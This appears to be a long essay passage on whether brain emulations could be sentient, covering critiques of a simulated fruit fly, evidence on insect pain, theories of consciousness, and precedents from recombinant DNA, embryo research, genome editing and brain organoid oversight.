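Eon's video persuaded many people because the fly moved like a fly. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, tested how strong that kind of evidence is by giving a fly's body a worm's connectome. They had begun the project in December 2025 and hurried to release it after Eon's announcement, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. *eLife* published the paper with its reviews in August 2026.

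The sphinx worked as follows:

1. The researchers simulated the nervous system of *C. elegans*, the worm that OpenWorm tried to emulate. They set the strength and sign of each connection much as Shiu and colleagues had for the fly.
2. They took a published model of a fly's body, with 42 actuators to move its six legs and 148 sensor signals reporting its posture and movement.
3. They mixed the sensor signals at random and fed them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, without regard to whether a neuron normally detects touch, chemicals or something else.
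4. They added an artificial neural network that converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs.
5. They trained this network by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. Here the score depended on how closely the legs followed recordings of real walking flies.

The training did not change the worm's connections. All the learning took place in the added network.

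The sphinx walked realistically, with lifelike joint angles and leg coordination. But worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in its whole body. The simulated worm neurons were active in regular cycles mainly because the stepping legs sent them rhythmic signals. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the model is "scientifically meaningless" and that nobody can learn anything about worms or flies from it.

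*The digital sphinx* also claims that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome, but it doesn't test this. One of the reviewers whose comments appear with the paper asked for that test and for another with the worm's connections shuffled. The same reviewer pointed out that copying a short stretch of walking may be fairly easy for a computer, so success may show little even when a model uses accurate biological data.

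Two reviewers doubted that the sphinx was entirely meaningless. Worms move by rhythmic wriggling, so their wiring may be good at producing rhythms that the added network could turn into steps. If so, the result might not extend to behaviours such as navigating by sight. One reviewer also asked how the researchers could have discovered that the model was useless if they hadn't known from the start. Someone who puts a fly's connectome into a fly's body has no such obvious warning that the model might be useless.

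The *eLife* editors judged the evidence for the basic claim "solid", and the missing tests don't weaken it. Even if the worm's wiring contributed a useful rhythm, the walking didn't require a fly's brain. The missing tests would show how little the connectome contributed.

Bayes' theorem gives a way to say how much lifelike movement is worth as evidence. Let $W$ be the observation that a virtual animal walks realistically. Then

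$$\frac{P(\text{faithful} \mid W)}{P(\text{unfaithful} \mid W)} = \frac{P(\text{faithful})}{P(\text{unfaithful})} \times \frac{P(W \mid \text{faithful})}{P(W \mid \text{unfaithful})}$$

The last fraction measures how strongly the walking favours a faithful emulation. If a trained network can make almost any brain model walk, the fraction is close to 1, and the walking hardly changes the odds. Shiu and colleagues' sugar test was much more informative. Shuffled connection weights almost never activated the feeding neuron, so the result favours the real weights over shuffled ones by about 100 to 1. The wiring clearly matters for this reflex, but the test gives no evidence about the rest of the brain.

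Eon's fly lies somewhere between these cases, because copied wiring helps select the action but trained controllers move the legs. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, told The Transmitter that any random network attached to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. A random network probably wouldn't make the fly feed reliably when sugar touched its leg, so the copied wiring helps explain the feeding, but it explains very little of the graceful walking that impressed viewers.

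### Tests that look inside the brain

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* criticises Eon's demonstration on similar grounds. It argues that a body programmed to balance and walk can hide a brain model's mistakes, because the controllers turn even noisy or badly timed signals into neat steps. The surroundings were also so simple that only one action may have made sense at each moment. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* suggests that the connectome could be replaced by a short script that tells the body to groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk.

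The glowing neurons beside the fly, the most brain-like part of the video, are misleading too. According to Carboncopies, they belong to the separate, largely decorative model of the visual system, which researchers trained on a visual task.

Carboncopies wants researchers to check whether an emulation's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, both during a task and when the fly is doing nothing in particular. One test would use the fly's compass, which Mineault describes as a physical ring of neurons in the brain whose activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. An emulation with a faithful compass should show the same moving activity without being trained to.

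A stricter test would be to teach a fly to avoid a particular smell, map its brain, and see whether the emulation avoids that smell and not others. A generic model could pass only by luck, because it wouldn't include what that one fly had learned. None of the published fly models has passed such a test, and an emulation built from a connectome without the strengths of individual synapses might never be able to.

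A panel could ask for these tests before accepting any claim about fidelity. It could also require laboratories to shuffle the wiring, repeat the demonstration and report how much worse the animal performed. That would partly answer the *eLife* reviewer's question about how to recognise a useless model. But passing every test would only raise $F$, because the tests compare brain activity, and a person can accept that two systems have the same activity while denying that both feel anything.

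### The dispute over "uploaded"

The argument about the word "uploaded" matters ethically because the word suggests that the computer contains the animal itself, along with its feelings. On an effective altruism forum, Braathen reasoned that because researchers had "fully copied" the fly's brain, the copy should in theory feel pleasure and pain. Marginal Revolution's *A Fly Has Been Uploaded* (2026) adopted Eon's word in its title and said the fly was "not a simulation", though it noted that Eon hadn't published the work.

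Experts who spoke to The Verge objected to the claim that Eon had uploaded a fly. The Verge's article, reproduced in TechYes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), quotes Jonathan Birch: "I don't think we should ever say 'uploaded animal'". He said that Eon is aiming for whole-brain emulation, which leaves out the rest of the animal. Tom McClelland, a philosopher at Cambridge, said that at best the company had uploaded some of the fly's mind. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, said that "the fly does not fly" and wanted a comparison with real behaviour on clearly defined measures.

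Eon's staff disagree about whether to call the fly "uploaded". Shiu told The Transmitter that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". Andregg stood by "uploaded" but told The Verge that uploading comes in levels. Preserving Hope replies that if using some of an animal's wiring counts as a partial upload, then Shiu and colleagues had already partly uploaded a fly in 2024, as had anyone else who built a model from anatomical data. The simulated fly also combines data from several animals, so it isn't a copy of any particular one.

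Birch's wording is better because "emulation" lets people ask how much of the brain a model reproduces without implying that an animal has moved into a computer. "Emulation" can also mislead if people forget to say how detailed the model is.

Andregg at first said that nobody knows what the fly's experience is, but later told The Verge that his group thinks the fly is "conscious in a limited sense" because "it can smell, see, taste, etc." But a smoke detector responds to smoke without smelling it. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects that they say they can't see, so even a human brain can detect something without experiencing it. Mineault says just as confidently that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He is very probably right about today's models, but his claim depends partly on disputed theories of consciousness.

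### Whether living flies feel anything

If living flies feel nothing, a faithful copy presumably feels nothing either. The evidence that living flies do feel something has become stronger in recent years. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues reviewed it in 2022, using eight criteria that Birch and others had developed for octopuses and crabs. The criteria include whether an animal has nerves that detect damage, whether those nerves connect to brain regions that combine information, whether painkillers change its responses, and whether it will put up with harm to gain something it values. The reviewers concluded that adult flies and mosquitoes met six of the eight, which they called strong evidence for pain.

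In 2011 Karla Kaun and colleagues trained fruit flies to associate a smell with alcohol, and the flies later crossed an electrified surface to reach the smell. A simple reflex would have made them turn back from the shock, so the flies seem to have weighed the smell against the shock. But a program could make the same choice by comparing two numbers, and nobody would conclude that it was in pain.

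In 2019, Thang Khuong and colleagues removed a leg from each of a group of flies. After the wounds healed, the flies tried to escape warmth that didn't bother uninjured ones, and they remained oversensitive for weeks. In people, a similar change can cause chronic pain. However, the researchers traced the flies' oversensitivity largely to lost inhibition in the ventral nerve cord, so it is less clear that the brain registered anything unpleasant.

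Other observations count against insect pain. In 1984 Craig Eisemann and colleagues noted that insects keep putting full weight on a crushed leg, and that a locust may go on eating while a mantis eats it. A mammal with such injuries would usually limp or stop feeding. This is good evidence that insects don't feel all the pain a mammal would, but they might still feel some kinds, such as pain from heat.

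In 2016, Andrew Barron and Colin Klein proposed that basic experience in vertebrates depends on midbrain structures that combine information about the body and its surroundings, and that part of the insect brain has the same function. That part includes the compass, so testing an emulation for a working compass also gives some evidence about whether it has the structures that matter on their theory. Brian Key and other critics reply that the midbrain's role in experience is uncertain, so resembling it proves little.

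The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which many scientists and philosophers signed in 2024, says there is at least a realistic possibility that insects have conscious experience. That seems about right for flies. The evidence that they are conscious is too strong to dismiss but much weaker than the evidence for mice. Mice share most of their pain anatomy with people, respond to the same painkillers, and choose to take them when injured.

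### What theories of consciousness imply

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what causes it, how it affects other states, and what behaviour it produces. If that is right, a complete emulation of a sentient mouse is sentient. Eon seems to take a similar view, since Gizmodo reports that Eon believes a simulation would be conscious if it perfectly reproduced every neuron's firing. Functionalists can still disagree about how much detail an emulation needs. One might think that copying the firing of neurons is enough, and another that the brain's slow chemistry is also essential.

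David Chalmers gave one of the best-known arguments for this position in 1995. Like Schwitzgebel and Garza, he imagines replacing a person's brain bit by bit, in his case with chips. They assume that her consciousness wouldn't fade along the way, while he argues for it. If it did fade, she would at some stage say she was in terrible pain while feeling only a little. She would be rational but badly wrong about her own experience, which Chalmers finds too implausible to accept. A sceptic can answer that this seems implausible only because nobody has ever met such a person, and that the chips would keep her talking the same way whatever happened to her experience.

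Searle and others think consciousness depends on biology. Searle observed that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and he thought a simulated brain likewise wouldn't be conscious. Functionalists reply that a simulated calculator really does add. Both comparisons are fair, but neither shows whether pain is more like rain or more like arithmetic. Anil Seth offers a more specific reason for doubt. He links feelings to how living bodies keep themselves alive by controlling things like temperature and energy. Software that only represented a falling body temperature wouldn't have to correct it to keep running.

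On a third view, Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole. An ordinary computer has the same chips and circuits whether it runs a spreadsheet or a mouse emulation, so on this theory its consciousness is negligible in both cases. A machine whose physical parts were connected like the mouse's neurons might be conscious.

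| Theory | Perfect emulation of a sentient mouse | Today's fly models |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism, with neuron firing as the level that matters | Sentient | Probably not, since most of the fly's normal activity is missing |
| Functionalism, with slow chemistry included | Sentient if it copies the chemistry | Almost certainly not |
| Integrated information theory | Not sentient to any important degree on an ordinary computer | The same |
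| Theories that require a living body | Not sentient | Not sentient |

The theories mostly agree about today's emulated flies, for different reasons. According to global workspace theory, a functionalist theory, information becomes conscious when a brain makes it available to many different processes at once. On a very permissive version of the theory, Shiu and colleagues' model might have a faint form of this, because activity spreads between its regions. But the model can't store what happened or use it to plan, so calling it a workspace would take a generous reading. The theories would disagree about a good emulation.

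### Which findings would change people's minds

Someone who doubts that emulations feel anything should become less confident if a mouse emulation developed signs of pain that nobody had built in or trained. For example:

- The emulation learns to avoid a place where it received a harmful stimulus, and accepts the stimulus only for a large enough reward.
- After an injury it chooses a virtual painkiller over food, and goes back to food once the injury has healed.
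- Its neurons show the same patterns as those of a living mouse in pain, including hours later.

The condition about training matters because, after the digital sphinx, a flinch from a network trained to imitate flinching mice should carry little weight. The same flinch would be far more informative if it came from copied wiring and disappeared when researchers shuffled the connections.

Someone who thinks emulations probably feel should become less confident if even a detailed mouse emulation failed such tests, or if biologists found that pain in living mice depends on something missing from the emulation. Evidence against sentience in the original animal would also matter. For instance, the case for protecting emulated flies would be weaker if the injured flies' sensitivity turned out to involve only the nerve cord.

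All these findings concern $A$ and $F$. Suppose an emulation's behaviour and neural firing eventually match those of a living mouse in every situation. A functionalist concludes that the emulation suffers. Someone who thinks suffering requires a living body says that an unfeeling copy would match the mouse equally well. Both expected every result, so by Bayes' theorem the evidence doesn't change the odds between their views, and further experiments on behaviour can't bring them closer to agreement.

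Experiments on people offer limited help. A volunteer with an artificial replacement for part of her brain could say whether her experience had changed, but if the replacement did exactly the same job as the tissue, she would say the same words either way. Researchers can get indirect evidence by testing theories of consciousness on healthy volunteers, whose reports everyone accepts, and then putting more trust in what the successful theory implies about software. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium tested integrated information theory against global workspace theory with 256 volunteers, and the results conflicted with important predictions of both. A clear winner would give people a reason to change their estimate of $S$, though a sceptic could still say that the winning theory holds only for living brains.

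The following values are invented, but they show how the three factors combine.

| | $A$ | $F$ | $S$ | Chance of sentience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's fly emulation | 40% | 5% | 50% | 1% |
| An early mouse emulation | 100% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| A perfect mouse emulation | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Better scanning and modelling can raise the chance that a mouse emulation feels anything from 10 per cent to at most 50 per cent. At that point a laboratory knows everything about the emulation except whether it feels, so it has to rely on a rule for acting under uncertainty, such as Sandberg's advice to treat an emulation like the animal it copies.

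The laboratory might not need a precise value of $S$ to decide. In the invented comparison between running a mouse emulation now and first spending a year on reflection, running it now was better only if the chance of sentience was below 2.5 per cent. With $F$ at 20 per cent, that requires $S$ to be below 12.5 per cent. Someone who wanted to skip the year of reflection would therefore have to be more than 87.5 per cent sure that software can't feel, and watching the emulation wouldn't make them any surer.

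## What happened when other sciences paused or went ahead

Biologists have several times had to decide whether to continue research before people agreed on its ethics. Four cases give emulation researchers some evidence about what to expect: recombinant DNA, human embryo research, heritable genome editing, and research on brain organoids, which are small pieces of human brain tissue grown from stem cells. Organoid research is the closest of the four to emulation.

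### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, which they called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. For most other work with animal genes they asked only for caution. They also wanted an international meeting to decide what should happen next.

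About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They replaced the pause with precautions scaled to how dangerous an experiment seemed. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules along these lines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than people had feared.

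The pause lasted about seven months, and Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere observed it. He was not a neutral witness, but the pause was easy to keep. It covered a short list of experiments in a few laboratories, its end was foreseeable, and some of the people asking for it were giving up their own work. Berg thought scientists should reach this kind of agreement early, while most of them work in public institutions, because it becomes much harder once companies dominate a field. That is discouraging for brain emulation, because a company already plans to emulate a mouse brain.

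The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting limited the agenda to safety and deliberately left out the genetic engineering of people and biological weapons. *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), the report of a later Asilomar conference, also describes the 1975 meeting as mainly about preventing accidental releases. The participants could therefore agree on rules without agreeing on the wider ethics. Experiments could also settle much of what they disagreed about, such as whether a weakened bacterium survives outside the laboratory.

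Their agreement didn't satisfy everyone. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of local residents studied them. After several months, the panel recommended allowing the work with some extra safeguards. People with no background in a field can therefore reach a usable decision about it fairly quickly.

An emulation laboratory could copy the 1974 pause most directly by waiting for a particular safeguard, such as secure storage for the emulation file or an automatic stop. The comparison is much weaker for the question of whether an emulation is sentient. The danger in 1974 was that an escaped bacterium would harm people, including the scientists themselves, and nobody doubted that people matter.

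### The 14-day limit

After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation in 1978, governments had to decide what scientists could do with human embryos in the laboratory. In 1984, a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that the law allow research for up to 14 days after fertilisation. Around day 14, a faint line called the primitive streak appears, the first sign of where the body will form. An embryo can rarely split into twins after that.

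The committee's members disagreed about the moral status of embryos. Three of the 16 opposed all research on them, and four others would have allowed research only on embryos left over from fertility treatment. Warnock thought having a definite limit was more important than having exactly the right one, and pointed out that everyone can count to 14. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990 and set up an authority to license every project. At least a dozen countries eventually adopted similar legal limits.

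People who believe that an embryo is a person from conception had lost a vote but had not changed their minds. For them, a rule that lets scientists destroy embryos until day 14 was a poor compromise, but it let the research proceed openly and under inspection while the country still disagreed about it. Of the four cases, this one best supports the view that emulation can have rules without an ethical consensus.

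The 14-day limit is weaker evidence that scientists will keep to a limit when it stops research they could otherwise do. For more than 30 years, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for close to 14 days. In 2016, teams at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York managed 12 or 13 days, and ended their experiments because of the limit. Scientists soon began asking for a longer one. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories and journals follow, took longer experiments off its list of prohibited research and said reviewers could consider them case by case where they were legal and had broad public support. This didn't change British law, but in 2024 the British authority proposed extending the limit to 28 days.

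Critics can fairly say that the 14-day limit came under pressure as soon as it restricted anyone's work, even though nobody had discovered that a 15-day embryo matters less than people thought in 1984. Supporters can answer that the benefits had become more concrete, since studying the third and fourth weeks might help to explain miscarriages. They can add that asking Parliament to change a limit is very different from ignoring it.

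Scientists can now use stem cells to make structures that resemble early embryos, without an egg or sperm. Parliament did not foresee these structures, and they appear to fall outside the British Act, so in 2024 a group of scientists, lawyers and ethicists wrote a voluntary code for them.

A laboratory could adopt a similar limit for emulation, such as ten seconds of simulated time for a whole mouse brain, and its computers could record whether it complied. But no known event in an emulation corresponds to the primitive streak, so the number would be more arbitrary than the 14-day limit. An embryo can also be 14 days old only once, whereas a laboratory could run a thousand copies of an emulation for ten seconds each, or return one emulation to its saved state every ten seconds. To be useful, the rule would have to limit the total simulated time across all copies and restarts.

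### Heritable genome editing

By 2015 scientists had a cheap and fairly precise way to edit genes, and a Chinese team had tried it on human embryos that could not develop into babies. A child born from an edited embryo can pass the changes on to later generations. The scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held an international summit in Washington that December. Its organisers said it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

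They attached this condition only to starting pregnancies, and supported further laboratory research. They didn't say whose consensus counted, how much agreement was enough or who would announce that society had reached it. They also had no power to enforce the condition. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that clinical trials might be permissible under strict conditions. The committee wanted continuing public discussion but did not make consensus one of the conditions.

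In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. The summit's organisers condemned the work as irresponsible. A Chinese court found that he and his collaborators had forged an ethics approval, and sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Several scientists abroad had heard about his plans, and some had tried to talk him out of them, but none spoke out publicly.

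The next two summits dropped the condition of consensus. The organisers of the 2018 summit said it was time to define a path towards clinical trials. They listed requirements such as independent oversight, a compelling medical need and long-term follow-up, but not consensus. In 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists tried to bring the condition back in an article in *Nature*. They proposed a moratorium of perhaps five years, after which any country that wanted to allow a particular use would first have to find broad agreement among its own people. The organisers of the third summit, in London in 2023, said that heritable editing remained unacceptable for the time being and called for more public debate, but they did not make consensus a condition.

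So nobody ever showed that the condition had been met, and the people who set it stopped asking for it. But according to the Asilomar Conference, the organisations that took up the subject after 2015 did build a consensus that heritable editing is still too risky. Whether it is too risky is an easier question than whether it would be right if it were safe. A participant at the conference complained that few if any organisations still pay continuous attention to the subject. Anyone who waits for agreement therefore has to consider who will keep the discussion going.

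Whether the restraint of 2015 held depends on how one counts. Almost every scientist complied, but one breach was enough to produce three children with edited genes. If 100 laboratories each have a 99 per cent chance of complying, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

This matters even more for emulation, because a single breach could give thousands of people a working file. A pause would be easier to keep before the first mouse emulation exists, while only a few well-funded groups could hope to make one.

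### Brain organoids

To make a brain organoid, researchers typically reprogram cells from a donor's skin or blood into stem cells and guide them towards becoming brain tissue. The cells arrange themselves into a ball a few millimetres across, with several types of neuron and coordinated electrical activity. According to the Asilomar Conference, an organoid can contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain, and researchers have kept some alive for nearly two years. Without blood vessels, oxygen can't reach the middle of a much larger one. Researchers get around this partly by joining organoids that resemble different brain regions, usually two to four of them, into assembloids.

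Organoid researchers are in much the same position as emulation researchers. They want a model that is as much like a brain as possible, but they have no accepted way to tell whether it feels anything. Organoids consist of living human neurons, so this problem remains even when nobody has to decide whether software can feel. A panel that settled the dispute about software would therefore still need a way to tell whether a particular emulation feels anything.

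Organoids also differ from brain emulations. An organoid in a dish has no senses or behaviour, and it lacks the connections between the thalamus and the cortex that many neuroscientists think mammals need to be conscious. Organoids have become more complex gradually, over more than a decade, whereas a good mouse emulation would have a whole brain's connections from its first run. Researchers could also copy an emulation with a keystroke, which they cannot do with an organoid.

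In 2018 Nita Farahany, Henry Greely and 15 colleagues called for an ethical framework in a *Nature* article, *The ethics of experimenting with human brain tissue*. They wanted researchers and the public to work out how they might detect sentience, what to tell donors, who would own the tissue and how to dispose of it. They argued for developing the framework while the tissue models were still simple, partly to maintain public acceptance of the research, but they didn't ask for a pause.

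Greely, a law professor at Stanford, described the underlying problem most fully in *Human Brain Surrogates Research*. His surrogates are stand-ins for a living human brain, such as organoids and animals with human brain cells. Scientists need them because most experiments on living people's brains would be unethical. But the more closely a surrogate resembles a human brain, the more useful it is and the harder it becomes to justify experimenting on it. Testing for nausea on an emulated hamster raises the same conflict.

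He doesn't think organoids have reached that point. In Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, he says he isn't worried yet. But he points out that an assembloid of 20 organoids could be about the size of a mouse's brain, and that mice almost certainly feel pain. Alysson Muotri, who grows organoids in San Diego, is one of the few experts who think they may already be conscious in "their own way".

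### Whether existing oversight was enough

The National Academies' *The Emerging Field of Human Neural Organoids, Transplants, and Chimeras* (2021) was the most thorough attempt to answer this question. Its sponsors asked for findings, not recommendations. The committee found that existing oversight could address many concerns about current and near-future research, and that organoids needed no additional oversight "until and unless they become significantly more complex". It thought organoids were extremely unlikely to feel pain or be conscious in the foreseeable future. Animal research committees already oversaw transplants into animals, although some lacked expertise in how human brain tissue might affect an animal's behaviour.

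Two of its other findings make this less reassuring. Most tests for pain and consciousness rely on observing a whole animal's behavior, so researchers can't use them on an organoid. And no national body in the United States was responsible for monitoring emerging science of this kind. Extra oversight was supposed to begin when organoids became complex enough, but nobody had a test for that or a duty to check whether it had happened.

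The International Society for Stem Cell Research reached a similar view in its 2021 guidelines. It saw no evidence that organoids could feel pain or be conscious, and it required only that laboratories report work on organoids in dishes. The Asilomar Conference points out that this rule applies however complex the organoid is, and that the society has made just three substantial revisions to its guidelines in 18 years. Both bodies were very probably right about the organoids of 2021, but they were less successful at specifying what would change their views.

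### The calls since 2021

In November 2025 a group led by Sergiu Pașca, a Stanford neuroscientist who makes organoids, called in *Science* for a continuing international process to monitor and guide the field. Days later, scientists, ethicists, lawyers, patient advocates and journalists met at Asilomar to discuss how such a process might work. In The Scientist's *Human neural organoid research needs better regulation*, Greely said he didn't expect the participants to solve the ethical problems but hoped they could set up a framework for "watching, thinking, and acting".

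The participants found that committees review one proposal at a time and don't see the whole field. One working group said that nobody knows how much organoid research is going on, because there is no central record. The participants agreed on the need for permanent monitoring, better communication with the public, and guidance broad enough to anticipate problems. They didn't agree on who should run the new system, who would pay for it, or how specific the consent from donors should be. A short summary from the Asilomar Conference (2026) calls for funding committed over five to ten years.

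Some participants proposed review triggers, which would partly fix the weakness of the 2021 guidelines. A trigger is a combination of size, complexity and function at which a laboratory would need an ethical review and not just have to report its work. Nobody has yet set numerical thresholds. Emulation researchers could do so more easily, because they can determine exactly how many neurons a model has, whether it can learn and how long it has run.

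The participants considered waiting until deeper questions were settled, but decided against it. They wanted philosophers and scientists to keep discussing capacities that organoids don't yet have, but didn't want to delay practical guidelines until those discussions produced results. Patient advocates said they did not want the research to slow down. Many of those present do this research, fund it or hope to benefit from it, so they were unlikely to ask for a halt. The participants also preferred advice to binding rules, and were vague about what would happen to a laboratory that ignored the advice.

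Britain has a similar gap. The Human Tissue Act 2004 doesn't cover material created outside the body, so organoids fall into what the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* calls a "regulatory lacuna". Its working group nevertheless thinks that legislating now would be premature and disproportionate, because organoids are nowhere near complex enough to warrant it. It wants the government to keep the question under review and look for faster ways to regulate new biotechnologies. Progress Educational Trust's *Securing an ethical future for research using neural organoids* adds that guidance should define sentience and identify which features of a model may indicate it. Holding off on legislation is sensible when a technology changes slowly, but it would be riskier for a mouse emulation, which could go from nonexistent to fairly complete in the time it takes to pass a law.

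Neural organoid research has also raised a problem with consent. Donors often agree to any future research on their cells, and The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* reports that organoids can live for 1,000 days or more. Some people who are happy to help stem cell research might object to a scientist putting their neurons into an animal or using them as a computer. A person who donated their brain for mapping could likewise object to someone later running an emulation of it, and a map lasts much longer than an organoid.

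A few ethicists defend continuing the research even if organoids become able to suffer. McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, compares deliberately creating conscious organoids, to learn where consciousness begins and then stay below that point, with carrying on without knowing and accepting the risk. He prefers the second option because good models of some brain disorders may need the capacity for distress, and he thinks the benefit to patients outweighs the harm. He would not require laboratories to stop if an organoid became conscious, and he admits that critics could call this speciesism.

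A laboratory could also carry on but agree to stop for a review whenever signs of consciousness appear. The reviewers could let the study resume if it needed a model that can suffer, though most studies probably wouldn't need one.

### Mice with human cortical tissue

Pașca's team had already put human organoids into the brains of newborn rats. Quanta Magazine's *Lab-Grown Human Cells Form Working Circuits in Rat Brains* (2022) describes how the human neurons joined circuits that process sensations and influence behaviour. But human neurons develop about 20 times more slowly than rodent neurons, so the rat's own cells had taken most of the available connections before the human cells were ready.

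On 16 September 2026 Konstantin Kaganovsky, Pașca and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had bred mice that never develop most of the cortex or the hippocampus, a region important for memory, so that fewer mouse neurons would compete with transplanted human ones. Soon after the mice were born, the researchers placed four human organoids in the empty space. According to WYSO's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease*, an NPR report, the mice lost about 14 million of their own neurons and gained around 4 million human ones.

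Pașca told NPR that the human tissue seemed to restore some of the lost memory and social behaviour. Other scientists were more cautious. Simon Schäfer, an organoid researcher in Munich, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice* that the team documented the anatomical connections well but didn't show that the tissue works as part of the brain. The mice could still help scientists study conditions such as cerebral palsy because, unlike ordinary mice, they had trouble walking after the researchers deprived them of oxygen.

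The team got bioethical advice beforehand and set up an outside committee that included patient representatives. The team ended the experiments when the human cells were about six months old, before they could form a connection that some researchers regard as a hallmark of consciousness. Farahany, an unpaid member of the committee, supports that decision but told NPR that the work enters "gray areas" without clear guidelines.

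Stopping at six months addresses only the consciousness that the human tissue might add. In *When sentience becomes a moving target*, Lavazza (2026) points out that a mouse may still feel pain after losing most of its cortex, because deeper parts of the brain may contribute to pain. He worries that the altered mice could suffer more, show their distress less clearly, or have unfamiliar experiences that nobody knows how to interpret.

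The published tests don't rule this out. All the groups of mice pulled away from heat and touch in much the same way, but an animal can do that by reflex. Lavazza reports that Farahany and the neuroscientist Anil Seth noticed that the mice with human tissue spent less time in the middle of a dark chamber than either ordinary mice or mice missing their cortex. Researchers usually treat this behavior as a possible sign of anxiety. If the tissue had only restored part of what was missing, we would expect these mice to fall somewhere between the other two groups.

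Lavazza wants welfare checks at fixed intervals as the tissue matures, and a committee that can pause or stop the study. He would also count the harm of producing the mice. The researchers culled most of the littermates with a normal cortex, to leave more resources for the others. Organoids led here to a new way of using laboratory animals, although many people hope they will replace them.

These mice reveal a weakness in Sandberg's principle of analogy. A committee can treat an emulated mouse like a living one only if it knows how a living one shows distress. The usual signs may become unreliable once scientists change the brain, and they may be unreliable in a faulty emulation for the same reason.

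The outside committee existed largely because the scientists were conscientious. Pașca had led the call for oversight in *Science*, and Kaganovsky attended the meeting at Asilomar. Schäfer notes that the stem cell society's guidelines require extra expert review for transplants like these, but they aren't legally binding. Hongkui Zeng of the Allen Institute expects scientists to try the method in pigs or monkeys, where the human neurons could live longer and form more useful circuits. A team less careful than this one might be the first to do so.

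### How much four cases can show

In three of the cases, scientists had to hold back from something they could do or were close to doing. They did so in 1974 and, as far as anyone knows, under the 14-day limit, but not with genome editing. Two successes and one failure are very weak evidence of how often pauses hold. If pauses held 90 per cent of the time, three independent attempts would produce this result about 24 per cent of the time. If pauses held only half the time, they would produce it about 38 per cent of the time.

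The two limits that held specified exactly what scientists could not do, and a licensing authority backed one of them. The limit that failed depended on a consensus that nobody could measure. This is a reason to prefer specific conditions for emulation, although the cases differ in many other ways, including how much fame a scientist could expect from going first.

None of the cases produced agreement on the deepest moral question, but people did reach useful agreements on how to contain bacteria, how many days embryos may be grown in the lab, and not editing babies yet. Existing review bodies were poor at spotting new kinds of research subject, and scientists usually had to point them out, as they did with organoids. Emulation has no equivalent of the stem cell society's guidelines, and a company that buys its data and runs only software may never have to submit a proposal to anyone.

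These four chosen cases can't prove a rule. People remember them because scientists argued about them in public, and a fairer sample would include research that went ahead without argument and pauses that have been forgotten. All four come from biology, and they aren't independent. David Baltimore signed the 1974 letter and chaired the 2015 summit, and the organoid researchers chose to meet at Asilomar because of what had happened there 50 years earlier.
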